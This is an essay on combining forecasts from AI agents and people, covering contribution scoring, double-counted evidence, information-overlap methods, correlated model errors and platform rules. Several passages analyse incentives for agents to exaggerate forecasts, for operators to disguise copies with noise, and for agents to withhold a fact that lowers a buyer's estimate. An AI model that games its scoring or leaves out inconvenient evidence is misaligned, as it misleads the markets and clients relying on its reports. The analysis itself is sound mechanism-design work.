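David Budescu and Eva Chen suggested judging forecasters by how much worse the crowd would do without them. Let A be the aggregate of all the forecasts and A₋ᵢ the aggregate without forecaster i. The forecaster's contribution is

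$$S(A,x) - S(A_{-i},x)$$

When a site pays forecasters according to how much they change the aggregate, someone who submits the mean of the other forecasts earns nothing, because the mean stays the same. If a hundred agents report the same article and the aggregate counts it once, removing any one agent leaves the aggregate unchanged, so the site no longer pays for that article a hundred times.

When all hundred agents find the same article, each earns zero, including the one that would have found it if nobody else had looked. A researcher could lose the whole reward because one other agent found the same thing. The site could instead use the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents might have arrived. The hundred agents would then share the reward equally. Operators would have a reason to run more copies, however, since one with nine copies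 would take 90 per cent of a reward shared with a single rival.

These results also depend on the aggregate counting the article only once, but a plain mean counts it once for each agent that reports it. Suppose ten forecasters submit 0.60 and one agent submits 0.69 after reading the article. The mean rises to 0.608. If a second agent reads the same article and also submits 0.69, the mean rises to 0.615. This is closer to the right answer, so the second agent earns a reward too, and each of the two earns about three-quarters of what one would have earned alone.

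Contribution scoring with a plain mean also rewards exaggeration. Suppose nine agents have submitted 0.40 and a tenth believes 0.60. Its honest forecast would bring the mean to 0.42, while submitting 1 would bring it to 0.46. If 0.60 is the right probability, the exaggerated forecast helps the crowd more and earns a higher score on average. Hiding the other forecasts makes this harder, but an agent that knows the market price can roughly guess them.

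Even an honest forecaster can earn credit for a bias when it is scored on its contribution to a combined forecast. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) measured what nine models contributed to a combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. More accurate models tended to contribute more. In a forecast for December 2021, though, including one biased model moved the combined forecast towards the truth because its error ran against the errors of the others. The credit was fair for that week, but the model would lose it if the others corrected their own bias. These were epidemiological models, so the study does not show how contribution scoring would affect language-model agents, which might learn to exaggerate. The scoring takes little computation, since it only requires recalculating the aggregate without each forecaster in turn.

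### One article, two reports

Suppose the price is 0.60, which means odds of 1.5 to 1, and two blind agents read the same article. Each reports evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning the evidence is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the merger will go through as if it will not. Because both reports come from the same article, the aggregator should multiply the odds by 1.5 once, giving 2.25 to 1, or 0.69. An aggregator that treats the reports as independent multiplies twice and gets 3.375 to 1, or 0.77.

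If nobody has traded on the article yet, the correct forecast is 0.69. Counting the article twice gives 0.77, which is eight points too high but still slightly closer than the original price of 0.60. If a third agent also counts it, the aggregate reaches 0.84, which is further off than the original price. With ten agents it reaches 0.99, even though the merger still has a 31 per cent chance of failing.

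The right answer would instead be 0.77 if the agents had read separate articles about unrelated facts, or 0.60 if traders had already read the article and moved the price there. The aggregator cannot work out from the agents' numbers which case applies.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin to illustrate the problem. One coin is drawn, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

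The simplest remedy is for agents to submit their evidence along with their forecasts. The aggregator can then count each article once and compare its publication time with the price history. It also needs to detect when two newspapers are reporting the same leak, which a language model could probably do, though not perfectly. Chen and colleagues go further, saying that agreement among copies of one agent should count as one source, but that is too strict if the copies found different documents.

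### Combining forecasts that share information

If agents submit only numbers, there are statistical methods that estimate how much information they share. Asa Palley and Jack Soll's method, from 2019, asks each forecaster for a second number, a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the method and extends it. If f̄ is the mean forecast and ḡ is the mean guess about the others, the estimate is

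$$\hat\theta = \bar f + k(\bar f - \bar g)$$

Suppose public information points to 0.60. Half the forecasters know nothing else, so they submit 0.60 and expect others to do the same. The other half also have private evidence that points on average to 0.80. They weight the public and private evidence equally, so they submit 0.70 on average, and their average guess of what others will submit is 0.625. The average forecast f̄ is then 0.65, and the average guess ḡ is 0.6125. The gap shows that private evidence is raising the forecasts, so the method moves the estimate further up.

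Palley and Soll set k = 1, which gives 0.69. Rilling sets k = 2, which gives 0.73, and proves that this is the largest fixed value that is never expected to do worse than the plain mean in a large crowd of this kind. The ideal k is 1/(hw), where h is the share of forecasters with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here the ideal k is 4, which recovers the full 0.80, but an aggregator would not normally know h or w.

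In twelve experiments on people, Rilling's version beat the plain mean every time, and it beat every other method in eight of them. In the experiments that used coin flips, the typical error fell by about 30 per cent when forecasters with extra information each had their own sample of flips. It fell by only 8 per cent when they all had the same extra sample, as copies of one model with the same search results would.

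Copiers also weaken the method. If only one forecaster in twenty has private evidence and the rest submit the public 0.60, both fixed versions give 0.61. The ideal k is then 40, so a one-point error in ḡ would move the estimate by 40 points. Asking an AI agent for a second number takes almost no extra compute, but Rilling's evidence comes entirely from people, and copies of one model may all make the same errors when guessing what others will forecast.

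Satopää and colleagues work from the overlap between forecasters' information instead. Each forecaster knows a share δ of all the information that could decide the question, and any two have a proportion λ of their information in common. When everyone knows equally much, their formula for the best combined forecast reduces to

$$\Phi\left(n\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-n\delta}}\;\bar z\right), \qquad n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

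Here z̄ is the mean of the forecasts after converting each to a position on the bell curve (0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1), and Φ converts the result back to a probability. The number n is the effective number of forecasters, with information overlap in place of error correlation. For two forecasters who both say 0.60 and each know a tenth of what there is to know, the combined forecast is:

| Overlap in information | Combined forecast |
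|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.63 |
| None | 0.70 |

The less information forecasters share, the further the aggregate should move from their average towards 0 or 1. An aggregator can estimate the overlap by comparing forecasts across many questions. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) shows that the covariance between two forecasters' predictions measures how much information they share, provided that both are calibrated. This method doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but it would be misleading for language models, which often aren't calibrated. An overconfident model would appear to have more information than it does.

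Alur and colleagues tested other ways of combining AI forecasts by running their forecaster several times on the 498 ForecastBench questions. A single run scored 0.118, where lower is better, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.114. A language model that read the ten forecasts and chose its own scored 0.117, worse than the mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Letting the supervising model search for facts to settle disagreements improved the score to 0.1125. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.60 into 0.67, improved it further to 0.108.

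That last step resembles the one Satopää and colleagues recommend for forecasters with separate information, but ten runs of one system share most of their information. Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to language models' tendency to hedge towards 0.50. If they are right, the multiplier corrects underconfidence and would worsen the forecasts of a model that is already overconfident.

Douven instead learned the weights from past results by fitting a logistic regression to 15 models' forecasts on 160 resolved Manifold questions. On 94 later questions, the regression was more accurate than any of the models and than simple averages of them, such as the mean and median. The method needs a track record for each model, which goes out of date whenever the developer releases a new version.

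### Different models, roles and sources

No aggregation method can supply evidence that all the agents missed, so operators also try to make the agents differ. In the quiz markets run by Begin and colleagues, mixing model families reduced shared errors the most, though the errors remained substantially correlated. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared a base architecture. An operator who picks the most accurate models will therefore tend to pick models that make similar errors. Adding a weaker but different model can help, but the operator must then pay several developers and maintain several systems.

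Giving copies of a model different roles is cheaper. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares this to what psychologists call the crowd within. Averaging several estimates from one person helps, though less than averaging estimates from different people. It helps more if the person starts from a different premise each time. In the quiz markets, assigning roles made errors less correlated, but any gain in accuracy was within the margin of error. Neither result comes from forecasting real events.

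Different sources may matter more than either. In the example of the shared article, replacing one agent's model with a rival developer's would still leave the aggregator with only one article. Satopää and colleagues point out that two people can take different things from the same text, so a second model might notice a paragraph that the first skipped. But a second article could contain information missing from the first. An operator could assign one agent to court filings, another to local newspapers and a third to the regulator's calendar.

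The drawback of giving agents different sources is that some sources are worse than others. Alur and colleagues' forecaster scored 0.114 with one search provider, 0.118 with a weaker one and 0.123 with no search. Sending half the agents to the weaker provider would make those agents less accurate, so it would help overall only if their mistakes differed enough from those of the other agents. The researchers didn't test a mixture of providers, which would be easy to do.

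### What platforms can do

A platform cannot control how agents do their research, but it can change what they see, what they must declare and what earns money.

| Rule | Tested on AI forecasters? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the consensus for a period | No. Estimize tested it on people | Users do without a useful number |
| Require traders to disclose their model | No | Hard to verify, and operators may regard it as a trade secret |
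| Track the effective number of forecasters | Only in quiz markets, by Begin and colleagues | Requires many questions that the same agents have answered |
| Subsidise thin markets | Only in a simulation, by Chen and colleagues | Up to 69.3 per yes-or-no market at b = 100 |
| Pay forecasters for evidence | Only in a simulation, by Chen and colleagues | Somebody must decide what is new |

**Hiding the consensus.** A forecasting site can hide the consensus from each user until they submit a forecast. An AI operator could get around this by submitting a throwaway forecast from a second account, so the site would do better to hide the consensus from everyone until a fixed date. A market that trades continuously has to show a price, but it could open with a sealed auction that collects orders for a day and fills them all at one price, so that the first traders could not copy one another. Neither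 method stops an agent from looking up the same question on a rival site.

A rule requiring agents to disclose which model they use would let traders give less weight to purchases by copies of the same model, but it would miss people who ask a chatbot and then trade by hand. Spiro describes AI as a single authoritative source that many individuals consult privately, and a register of agents would not record those consultations. *Unanimously Bullish* cites research showing that stock orders for hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with investors relying on the same models.

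A platform could calculate the effective number of independent opinions from the errors of its most active accounts, but it should not reward accounts for raising that number. An operator can make copies of an agent look independent by adding random noise to their answers, which lowers the correlation between them and makes the forecasts worse. With only 50 resolved questions, the measured correlation between two agents is also typically off by about 0.1. The number is more useful as a warning, for example when a price rests on many accounts but only one or two independent opinions.

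**Subsidies.** A sponsor could subsidize a thousand yes-or-no LMSR markets with b = 100 for at most $69,300, and would lose less if prices ended far from certainty. How much a subsidy helps depends on what else about the market has been improved. Chen and colleagues simulated contracts on whether datasets would come out on time, with a sponsor dividing a fixed budget between trading subsidies, gathering evidence and checking outcomes. Making it perfectly easy to trade raised their overall measure of market quality by 0.37 when it was the first improvement, and by nothing when it was the last. Better evidence added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. A subsidy also pays whoever trades first, so when the answer will soon be in the newspapers, much of the money goes to the people who read the news fastest.

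**Paying for evidence.** A platform could pay agents directly for the evidence they find. In the same simulation, paying for each report filled the record with repeats and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. Paying only for new evidence avoided this. In six runs, Claude models read the news and traded for clients. When the platform paid only for new evidence, clients of Sonnet, the stronger model, earned 12.5 more on average than clients of Haiku. When it paid for each report, the difference shrank to 2.9, which was within the margin of error.

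Paying for new evidence can still tempt an agent to leave out part of what it knows. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening. One fact raises the chance to 40 per cent, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20 per cent. A buyer who sees only the first fact expects it to improve her logarithmic score by 0.31, while a buyer who sees both expects an improvement of only 0.04. A seller paid according to how useful the buyer thinks the information is will therefore withhold the second fact.

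Paying after the outcome is known removes that temptation. If the true chance is 20 per cent, persuading the buyer to forecast 40 per cent makes her expected score worse by 0.05, while telling her both facts improves it by 0.04. But the platform has to wait for the question to resolve, which may take months, and the agent's operator has to cover the research costs until then.
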